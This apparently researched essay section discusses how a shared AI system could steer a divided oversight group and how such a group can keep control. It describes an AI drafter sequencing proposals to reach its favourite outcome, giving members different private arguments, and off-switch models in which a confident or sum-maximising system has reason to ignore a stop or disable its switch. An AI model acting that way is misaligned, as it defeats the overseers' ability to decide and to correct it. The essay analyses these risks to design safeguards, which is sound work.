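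The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same day. It could not adopt an agenda because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. Six hours later, its president was still looking for a solution, The Straits Times reported. A single state could hold up the talks before any discussion of weapons began. An oversight group can avoid this by letting a simple majority decide procedural questions, such as who attends and what is on the agenda, even if important decisions need more votes.

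When the talks ended on 21 November, the parties had agreed to develop an international instrument within two years, but they had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that government experts will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how well states were carrying out the existing convention.

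A different voting rule might have produced a negotiating mandate. If the roughly 100 supporters of binding rules were all parties to the convention, they would make up 78 per cent of it, more than enough for a two-thirds majority. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted would make up 55 per cent, a simple majority. But states that lost the vote could have refused to join any resulting treaty. The best argument for consensus is that the military powers will have agreed to any rules it produces. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia has said it remains committed to the convention and wants to strengthen it. Russia may be persuaded by this argument, or it may simply prefer a forum where it has a veto.

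The majority can also move to another forum. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) points out that military powers have no veto in the General Assembly. After an earlier round of failed talks, Amnesty International urged willing states to start a separate process, as others had done for landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty made this way could be stricter and might arrive sooner, but it would bind only the states that joined. The electricity group doesn't have this option, because three members can't leave and apply their own setting to a grid that all five share. Its founding agreement therefore has to include a way to resolve deadlock.

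## Handling options and advice that come from the system

Without a vote, the system can still shape a group's decisions by writing the proposals and supplying the forecasts and arguments that members rely on. This can happen even when the group has good rules for voting and deadlock.

### Writing the only proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows how much power comes from writing the only proposal. In its model, an official proposes a level of public spending, and voters either accept it or get the default. An official who wants high spending asks for the largest amount that a majority still prefers to the default.

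Suppose the electricity group decides by three votes out of five, and the drafter wants a setting of 10. The drafter has to win over Member 5, the middle member, who prefers a setting of 5. If the default is 0, Member 5 prefers any setting between 0 and 10 to the default, so a proposal of 9.9 passes with the votes of Members 5, 7 and 9. If the default is 4, Member 5 already has almost what it wants, and nothing above 6 passes.

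| Default | Highest setting the drafter can get with three of five votes | With four of five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 10 | Just under 6 |
| 2 | Just under 8 | Just under 4 |
| 4 | Just under 6 | 4, the default |
| 5 | 5, the default | 5, the default |

The drafter gains most when the default is worst, which is one more reason to choose the default carefully. A higher threshold weakens the drafter, who then needs Member 3's vote as well, but it also makes a bad default harder to change. A drafter can also gain by proposing nothing, as the chair did by keeping a setting of 8 from going to a vote.

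The simplest remedy is open amendment, which lets any member propose another setting before the final vote. If someone proposes 5 against 9.9, 5 wins by four votes to one. This takes enough time and a member willing to speak up, but no expertise in forecasting.

A second drafter helps if its goal differs from the first's. Suppose one drafter's goal is 10 and the other's is 0, and the members choose between the two drafts before comparing the winner with the default. Each draft then has to be closer to 5 than its rival, so both drafters move towards 5. A second drafter whose goal was 9 would propose 9 and win. Two copies of the same AI model might have much the same goal, so the group would do better to get its second draft from a member's own staff or from a different company's model.

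The group could also require the system to publish the options it considered and rejected. Members would then know that it had rejected option 5, but the result would change only if someone could bring that option back to the vote. Members probably wouldn't read a list of 200 rejected options. There seem to be no experiments that test either a second drafter or a list of rejected options when the drafter is an AI system.

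### Voting on several issues at once

When options lie on a single scale, the member in the middle limits what a drafter can get, but this limit can disappear when a vote covers several issues. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a drafter can then often lead a majority to almost any outcome by choosing the right order of proposals.

Suppose the five members have to divide 100 megawatt-hours of cuts among their own customers, and the drafter wants to spare Member 1.

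| | Member 1 | Member 3 | Member 5 | Member 7 | Member 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| First proposal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| Second proposal | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Members 1, 3 and 5 vote for the first proposal because it halves their cuts. Members 1, 7 and 9 then vote for the second, which reduces theirs. Both proposals win a majority, but four of the five members end up worse off than they were at the start.

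In McKelvey's model, voters think only about the current vote. Experienced members would expect the second proposal, and later research found that such foresight limits a drafter who has to fix the whole sequence of proposals in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that in many settings this limit does not apply to a drafter who can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. An AI system that writes a new draft after every vote is in this position.

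An earlier version of the paper, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), uses an example with four policies. Here, each policy could be a package combining a setting, the length of each cut and a way of paying for backup generators. Plan D is the default.

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Drafter | A, B, C, D |
| Voter 1 | D, A, B, C |
| Voter 2 | B, C, D, A |
| Voter 3 | C, D, A, B |

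The drafter can make three proposals, and whichever plan wins the last vote takes effect. It proposes C, then B, then A, and all three pass. In the last vote, Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B. If the voters reject C in the first vote, the drafter would use its two remaining proposals to move from D to C and then to B. If they accept C, the next two votes lead to A. The first vote is therefore a choice between A and B, and Voters 1 and 3 again choose A. All three voters end up with A, which they like less than D, the plan they started with.

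Fewer proposals would have reduced the drafter's power. With two proposals, it could have reached only B. With one, it could have reached only C, which two of the three voters do prefer to D.

Ali and colleagues prove that the drafter always gets its favourite outcome, given enough rounds, if every other outcome has an alternative that both the drafter and a majority prefer. In the standard model of voting, where each issue is a separate dimension, this condition almost always holds with three or more issues but not with one or two. The drafter can also create the condition by adding money or favours to a proposal, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule. Requiring four of five votes wouldn't prevent this, because the result holds for any voting rule that gives no single member a veto. The drafter doesn't have to give anyone money or favours in the end, so an auditor who looked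 only at the final plan might see nothing wrong.

The result also depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite other models in which bargaining can continue indefinitely and the drafter has much less power. A time limit can help a group escape deadlock, but it also strengthens whoever writes the proposals.

These theorems assume that the drafter knows what each voter wants. A human chair rarely does, but a system with access to years of minutes and votes might come close. The electricity group could vote on one issue at a time and limit the system to one draft per issue. Open amendment is less certain to help here than when the options lie on a single scale. Ali and colleagues report that their result carries over to a procedure called open-rule bargaining, so an amendment stage may achieve little if the drafter still controls it, and the right to amend should therefore belong to the members.

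### Whether groups resist bad advice better than individuals

Most early experiments on AI advice tested people working alone. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several American states had used. In the data collected, 93 people decided alone, and 92 groups of three discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed.

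The groups followed the COMPAS program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were no more accurate, although they were more confident when they rejected a wrong prediction. Relying on COMPAS was risky because it was right on only 56.7 per cent of the set of cases that the test drew from. The participants had some warning, since they had already seen it get three of eight practice cases wrong.

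The chat logs show one way this happened. Some groups used the program's prediction to settle disagreements, in effect giving it a casting vote that no rule provided for. Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging cases relied on it less but were no more accurate. An oversight group therefore can't assume that having five members, even very different ones, will protect it from bad advice.

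COMPAS gave a prediction without arguments, but newer systems can also provide explanations. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied quiz teams advised by language models. They ran two tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. For some questions, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

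| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams were very good at recognising a correct answer. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent of cases and missed a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent. They also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27 per cent of the time at the start and 75 per cent later.

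However, an AI's agreement could mislead a team. If a team's first answer was wrong and one of the AIs repeated it, the team failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Confidence scores hardly helped, because teams that used them to revise an answer were right only 52.3 per cent of the time.

These results are encouraging but hard to apply to a committee. The organisers chose questions on which humans and AI systems have different weaknesses, and a good quiz answer often sounds right once someone says it, which isn't true of a demand forecast. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so it can't show how much writing down a first answer helped.

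### More advisers

A second opinion may not help a group that distrusts one adviser to decide more accurately. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this on individuals who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, those who saw another person's judgement alongside the AI's followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, so their accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer to decide. The results were much the same in a second experiment, with 516 participants, whether the second opinion was said to come from a person or from another AI.

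The third experiment let 336 participants ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked relied less on wrong advice without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. This finding is weaker than the other two because people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AI models. The first of their two studies, with 260 participants, compared panels of one, three and five models. Each model was right 70 per cent of the time. Three models were better than one for predicting incomes (73.7 per cent correct against 70.6) and the outcome of speed dates (a median of 68 per cent against 64), but not for predicting reoffending. Five models were not significantly better than one on any of the tasks.

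Agreement among the models made a larger difference. The table shows how often participants in the three-model condition kept a correct answer when two or all three models contradicted it.

| Task | All three models wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Speed dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting model made people much more likely to hold on to a correct answer, but also less likely to accept good advice. In the income task, they adopted a correct answer 90 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was divided. Advice from a panel of five that split three to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

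An oversight group most needs to check unanimous advice when its advisers are likely to make the same mistakes. For instance, three models that all use Member 7's outage records could produce matching forecasts that leave out rural demand.

### AI as opponent and mediator

An AI system can also argue against the group or speak for a member who is afraid to. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot designed to speak for such a member. A member with a minority view writes to it privately, and it rephrases the objection and presents it to the group as its own, to protect the member from pressure by colleagues.

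A later experiment suggests that this can backfire. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups made decisions such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions encouraged the seniors to avoid risks and the junior to take them, and the seniors decided together whether the junior should get a bonus. Each group did one task without AI and one with it. In some groups the chatbot only made its own counterarguments, while in others it also passed on the junior's objections.

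When the chatbot only gave counterarguments, the juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. When it passed on their objections, their sense that it was safe to disagree fell by about 1.4 points, and they were less satisfied. Some had seen the group ignore their idea because it seemed to come from a machine. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

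Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time, so the juniors' higher satisfaction is weak evidence of greater influence. Because the tasks had no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the chatbot improved the decisions. A committee can reasonably use an AI system to raise counterarguments, but members should make their own objections or ask a person to make them.

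AI has had better results as a mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called the *Habermas Machine*. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted several statements meant to express what the group could agree on. It chose which drafts to put forward by predicting how each person would rank them. The members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

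This is useful for a divided oversight group, because a system that reads every objection and produces a new draft within minutes could find a compromise that tired negotiators would miss. But the study's participants were members of the public discussing questions such as the voting age, and they had no power to carry out what they agreed on. Representatives with instructions from their organisations might be less willing to compromise. The statement a group prefers may also be inaccurate. A mediator that selects the drafts has the agenda power described by Romer and Rosenthal, so members should still be able to write their own drafts.

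### Persuasion

AI systems can be more persuasive than professionals. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI out-persuaded debate champions. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

The finding means that the group can't treat its own agreement with the system as evidence that the system is right, as the farm experiment with data analysts also suggests. It doesn't show that such a system could persuade a committee of anything, because committee members know the subject, answer to their organisations and can compare notes, while someone deciding whether to donate to charity does so alone. Persuasive advice can also be good, and members who change their minds because of a good argument have benefited.

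A persuasive system may need to change very few minds to get its proposal approved. Suppose two members of a five-person group support the proposal, and the system has a 20 per cent chance of winning over each of the other three in a private conversation. If approval takes three votes, the system has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, chance of success. If approval takes four votes, the system has to win over at least two of the three, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Both figures assume that the outcomes of the conversations are independent.

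Private conversations also let the system give each member a different argument. It could tell Member 1 that a setting of 6 will protect factories next winter and tell Member 9 that the same setting will lead to 8 the year after. Nobody would notice unless the two compared what they had heard. A group can reduce this risk by having the system send everyone the same briefing and by letting all members read a record of any individual conversations.

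### When overrides improve decisions

Resisting the system's advice may also do harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether advertised prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers selected the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time, according to three independent car experts.

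Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of cases. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so overriding introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one. On average, participants were right 64 per cent of the time, and they would have done better by always following the advice. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical data, which made them follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

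Other evidence is mixed. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that, in the more specialised task of reviewing court judgments against defendants who have not responded, people with AI help caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either people or the AI alone.

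An override rate alone is weak evidence of whether overrides help. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations with two possible answers each, and 25 are wrong.

| What the members do | Overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 0 | 75 |
| Override as often, and as accurately, as the car buyers | 30.5 | 64 |
| Override 25 recommendations at random | 25 | 62.5 |
| Override exactly the 25 wrong ones | 25 | 100 |

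The ideal override rate equals the system's error rate, but two groups with that same rate can get very different results. What matters is whether people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference, which is how *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance. Overrides improve accuracy if

e × s > (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, s is the share of wrong recommendations that people override, and f is the share of correct ones they override. For the car buyers, s was 39 per cent and f was 28 per cent. At those rates, overriding would increase accuracy only if the system were wrong more than 42 per cent of the time. COMPAS was wrong about that often in the group experiment, so the same habit of overriding could be harmful with one system and mildly useful with another.

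One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. Suppose the electricity system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the members have the car buyers' error rates. Overrides are then worthwhile only if following wrong advice is at least 14 times as bad as rejecting correct advice. That could be true when the system proposes disconnecting a building that may house patients on ventilators, but not when it proposes dimming street lights.

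This calculation applies only to questions with a correct answer. A forecast of Tuesday's demand can be checked by Wednesday. Whether households or industry should bear the cuts is a value judgement, so members who change the system's setting from 6 to 5 because they care more about factories have not made an error. The group should therefore measure the accuracy of overrides only on forecasts and other factual questions.

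Even then, learning is slow. If the system makes 50 forecasts a year and 5 per cent are seriously wrong, the members have only two or three bad forecasts a year to catch. They could practise on old forecasts, some with deliberate errors added. Suppose they review 40 forecasts, 20 of them wrong, and override 14 of the wrong ones (s = 70 per cent) and 2 of the good ones (f = 10 per cent). Their overrides then help if the system is wrong more than one time in eight. If it is wrong less often, the members would do better to ask for more evidence before overriding a forecast.

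### A procedure for meetings

The experiments and the theory of agenda control suggest the following procedure for decisions that can wait for a meeting.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Separate factual questions from choices about who should bear the costs, and vote on one issue at a time. | Theory only; untested with an AI drafter |
| Have each member write down a forecast and a preferred setting before seeing the system's. | Quiz teams did well after a similar step, but no experiment isolated its effect |
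| Send everyone the same briefing, and record any private conversations with the system. | Untested; a precaution against persuasion |
| Get a second draft from someone with different interests, and list the options the system rejected. | Theory supports the second draft; both are untested |
| Let members request a second opinion instead of adding one to every briefing. | Some support from experiments on individuals |
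| Let the system argue against the leading proposal, but don't use it to pass on members' objections. | One experiment on groups, which measured satisfaction but not the quality of decisions |
| Let any member add an option before the final vote. | Strong in theory for a single scale, weaker for several linked issues |
| Record every override of a factual recommendation and check later whether it was right. | Measures a known problem; untested as a way to improve decisions |

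People who write down their views first may then defend them, as some quiz teams did when an AI repeated their mistake. Keeping the first answers private until after the vote might make them easier to change.

A second draft costs more, so it makes sense to use one only for decisions that are hard to reverse. The electricity group could test whether it is worth the money by drawing lots to decide which meetings get one. If the final settings were much the same with and without a second draft, the members could spend the money on better forecasts.

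## Telling the system whom to obey when its principals disagree

Members can settle a question in a meeting and still send the system conflicting orders an hour later. Suppose a power station fails at two in the morning, and Member 1 orders a setting of 1 while Member 9 orders 9. The system has to act before anyone can call a vote. Its response depends on the rules the group has given it or, if there are none, on the behaviour it learned in training.

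### Ranking, adding, voting or waiting

Under a fixed ranking, the system obeys the highest-ranked member who has given an order. If Member 1 comes first, the setting is 1, whatever the other four want. A ranking is quick to apply and easy to check afterwards. But lower-ranked members have a say only when everyone above them is silent, and Member 1's final say makes capture easier. The group can limit this by using a different ranking for each subject, for example with Member 7 first on forecasts and Member 3 first on public announcements.

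The system can instead weight each member's interests and choose the setting with the highest weighted total. If each member's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred setting, equal weights produce the average of the preferred settings, which is 5 for the five members. This method takes everyone's interests into account, but the system has to know how much each member minds each outcome.

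Voting works at two in the morning only if members have filed their votes in advance, and votes filed in October may be out of date by January. The system can keep the default until the members agree, but the grid may overload before anyone answers the phone. In an emergency, the electricity group might rank that week's duty member first until morning, then vote at the next meeting on whether to replace that member's instruction.

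The group has to choose whom the system obeys, because better engineering can't settle it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that whose interests a system serves is a question of governance. A system can perform almost perfectly and be open to inspection but still pursue one group's goals at another's expense.

### How developers rank principals

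A group that builds on a commercial AI model inherits the developer's ranking of principals. In the constitution for its Claude models published in January 2026, Anthropic names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, *operators* (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, but users keep some protections that operators can't remove. Anthropic also rules out some instructions no matter who gives them, such as instructions to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, which the next section covers.

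The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds the product, then the user's. Default guidelines, which any of these three can change, come last.

Both documents give less guidance on principals of equal rank. Anthropic lets the operator tell Claude which user has authority over what, so one user could control a project's design and another its resources. It compares this to how complex organisations work, but doesn't specify what Claude should do when two users with the same authority disagree. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. That makes sense when one user changes their mind, but in the electricity group it would give the decision to whoever sent the last message.

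The group can avoid this by writing its own rule into the operator's or developer's instructions. Whoever can edit those instructions then outranks every member, so changing them should require a vote. The company that makes the AI also still outranks the group. For example, when principals disagree about safety, Anthropic reserves the final say for its official decision-making processes. Both companies revise these documents, so the group should check the current version.

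### Adding up interests

The best-known argument for adding up interests comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in the 1950s. It uses the idea of a *Pareto-optimal* policy, one that nobody could improve for one principal without making it worse for another. If the principals agree on how likely each outcome is, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their interests. Suppose Members 1 and 9 share a system and value four policies as follows:

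| Policy | Value to Member 1 | Value to Member 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Favour industry | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 |
| Favour households | 0 | 10 |
| Cut streets at random | 4 | 4 |

The system favours industry if Member 1's weight is above 0.7, favours households if the weight is below 0.3, and compromises in between. It never cuts streets at random, whatever the weights, because both members prefer the compromise.

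The theorem does not determine the weights, so the principals have to choose them. Giving Member 9 a weight of zero is also Pareto-optimal, though Member 9 would be unlikely to sign such an agreement. The values also have no natural common unit. If Member 1 multiplied all its values by ten, it would gain ten times the influence unless someone divided its weight by ten.

### When principals expect different things

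Harsanyi's result depends on the principals having the same beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show what changes when their beliefs differ, using an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

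If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to sharing.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. It gives one person the whole cake if that person's weight is above two thirds, since 30 times the weight is then more than 20. Otherwise it cuts the cake in half.

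Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to do two things. It must judge how well an action serves each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and it must adjust the weights as evidence comes in:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the principal gave to what happened

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice then has 90 per cent of the total weight, so she gets the whole cake.

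The proof treats the starting weights as the odds of an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the robot should satisfy her wishes. If it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. The robot can't see the coin, but each of Alice's successful predictions is evidence for heads, so the robot should increasingly act as she wants. If the two have the same beliefs, the evidence never favours either one, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's sum.

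Small differences in belief can have large effects over time. Suppose Members 1 and 9 start with equal weights. Member 9 believes each winter week has a 0.6 probability of being unusually cold, and Member 1 believes the probability is 0.4. Each cold week multiplies the ratio of their weights by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in Member 9's favour, and each mild week divides it by 1.5. After ten cold weeks in a row, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

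| Weeks that turned out cold | Member 9's weight | Member 1's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 of 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 8 of 10 | 92% | 8% |
| 10 of 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 60 of 100 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

If the system uses the weighted average of the settings the two members want, ten cold weeks move the setting from 5 to almost 8.9. In the table, neither member changes its forecast. If Member 1 learned from the first few cold weeks, it would lose weight more slowly.

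Luck can have the same effect. If each week is in fact equally likely to be cold or mild, both members' forecasts are wrong by the same amount. After 100 weeks, there is still a 37 per cent chance that one member has at least 98 per cent of the weight.

### A fair bet or a slow loss of control

The shift in weights settles a bet that both principals wanted to make. Critch and Russell point out that such bets make a shared system more attractive. Without them, two countries might prefer to build separate systems and race each other, leaving less time for safety. A principal who understood and agreed to the rule has little reason to call it unfair after losing the bet.

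But some of these gains exist only in the parties' expectations. Although Alice and Bob expect 54 between them, the bet always gives them 30 in total, because one gets the whole cake and the other gets none. Sharing the cake would have given them 40. Both prefer the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

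The rule also gives members who forecast well more power over questions of value, even though being right about January temperatures doesn't give Member 9 a better claim to electricity. Critch (2017) observes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that the rule links what is true to what the machine ought to pursue, and that many people consider this a mistake. A member who can afford better meteorologists would also tend to gain weight in the system's decisions every winter.

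The loser may well not keep to the deal. Once Bob sees that the cake is red, he expects to get none of it under the deal and would rather have half. If the loser can always force an equal split, the bet gains them nothing and both are back at 20. If the loser can force one only half the time, each still expects 23.5 beforehand, so even an unreliable promise is worth something. In the electricity group, a member with 2 per cent of the weight would still have its vote and could look for allies to stop the system.

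Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave for future work the case in which principals keep some control over the system, as an oversight group always does. Critch adds that the theorem doesn't consider what each side could get by walking away. It also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have chosen to go on disagreeing. In practice, a member might give up some weight in return for a colleague's data.

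For a system that people depend on, fixing the weights and letting members who disagree about the weather bet money instead is probably better. If members insist on shifting weights, they can set a minimum weight for each member. Guaranteeing each of the two at least 25 per cent would keep the setting from ever rising above 7, but they would give up part of the bet they both wanted.

### Why members may misstate what they want

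A system that adds up its members' interests also has to find out what those interests are, and members can gain by misleading it. Suppose the electricity system takes the average of the five settings that members report. With honest reports, it chooses 5. If Member 7 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.6, which is closer to what Member 7 wants. Members 1 and 3 can respond by reporting 0, and Member 9 by reporting 10. The average is then 5 again, but the system now has false information about four of its five principals.

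The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a rule can lead to three or more outcomes, either one person decides alone or someone will sometimes gain by misstating their preferences. In 1978 he extended the result to rules that use chance. Letting a randomly drawn member choose gives members no reason to misstate their preferences, but it produces the erratic settings described in the discussion of lotteries.

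One exception is a system that takes the middle report. It gives nobody a reason to lie when the options fall on a single scale and everyone prefers settings closer to their own favourite. For example, if Member 7 reports 10, the middle report is still 5. This generally stops working when a decision covers several issues at once. Payments can also make honesty worthwhile, but members with more money may find them easier to afford.

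Research on *assistance games* studies systems that learn what a person wants by watching what they do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends these games to several people, with a robot that tries to maximise the sum of their interests. The paper shows that Gibbard's theorem applies, because people can exaggerate through their actions as well as their words. It also presents a program that, for one common learning method, computes the misleading demonstration that most benefits the person giving it. The program ran very quickly in a small simulated world, so designers can't rely on cheating being too difficult.

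Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay learned from messages on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The pranksters lost nothing by sending these messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would not have been corrupted this way if it had learned from people's work accounts.

The proposed solution, called a *collegial* mechanism, is therefore to have people demonstrate their preferences through work whose results they have to live with. Suppose each outcome is worth a whole number of points from 0 to M, and a person cares more than M times as much about the result of their own work as about what the robot does later. By giving a misleading demonstration, they would then lose more from their own work than they could gain from the robot's later behaviour, so honesty is always best.

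It also helps if less depends on the group's result. With three people voting on three options, one third of the possible sets of preferences give a voter a reason to consider the others' votes. If voters also receive what they vote for, and care about that as much as about the group's result, the share falls to one ninth.

The electricity group could try this by letting each member manage the cuts among its own customers for a month while the system observes. If Member 7 exaggerated, its own customers would suffer the consequences. But Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, an earlier paper with the same main title, that people care less about the immediate results of their demonstrations the more often the robot acts afterwards. A month of inconvenience matters little compared with influencing a system that will run for ten years.

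A robot that learns by watching people choose their favourites can also miss a good compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it first. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues propose rewarding people only for options they haven't picked before, so that they also reveal their second and third choices. The robot then draws an option at random, usually favouring those that people picked early. Their guarantee covers the worst case as the number of options grows. In this small example, the robot would choose the compromise only about 30 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if all three options were equally likely.

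### The off switch with one human

Principals need to be able to stop a system, however well it learns their wishes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would allow this. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. It aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

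Suppose the robot thinks its planned action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20.

| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human never gains by disabling its off switch. If the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad, it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone and waiting for the human to decide, because the human stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm.

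The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting for that decision is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 46 per cent. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, the limit falls to under 10 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A highly confident system might likewise treat its overseers as too unreliable to be allowed to switch it off.

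More recent papers modify the game but still assume a single human. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both sides private information and puts a penalty on asking and checking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a human who has several conflicting goals and can't always compare two outcomes. That nearly describes a divided committee, except that only one person controls the switch.

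*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second machine. In some of its cases, a machine becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational, so intuition can be a poor guide when there are more than two players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the addition of a second human to future work, and no formal model with several overseers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

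### Whose "stop" counts

The argument for keeping the switch can fail when there are two overseers. Suppose a planned action is worth 10 to Member 9. To Member 1 it is worth either 2 or −6, and only Member 1 knows which. If Member 1 says stop, the system learns that the action is worth −6 to Member 1. The total value of acting is still 10 − 6 = 4, compared with 0 for stopping. A system that maximises the sum would do better to ignore Member 1, or to disable its switch in advance.

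A majority can have the same problem. If the action takes 2 points from each of three members and gives 5 points to each of the other two, the total is again 4, and the system has a reason to resist a stop that three of five members want. Shifting weights make the conflict worse. After the ten cold weeks, a loss of 500 to Member 1 counts for less than a gain of 10 to Member 9.

The right to stop the system should therefore be separate from the weighted sum of users' interests. The formal model in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work. It uses weights to balance the users' interests, but hard rules first limit what the system may do. The paper uses such rules for rank and for access to private information, and a rule to obey any valid stop command could be added. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean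 Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown, in a game with one human, as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. In that game, the system must never block a shutdown that the human wants or cause one that the human doesn't want.

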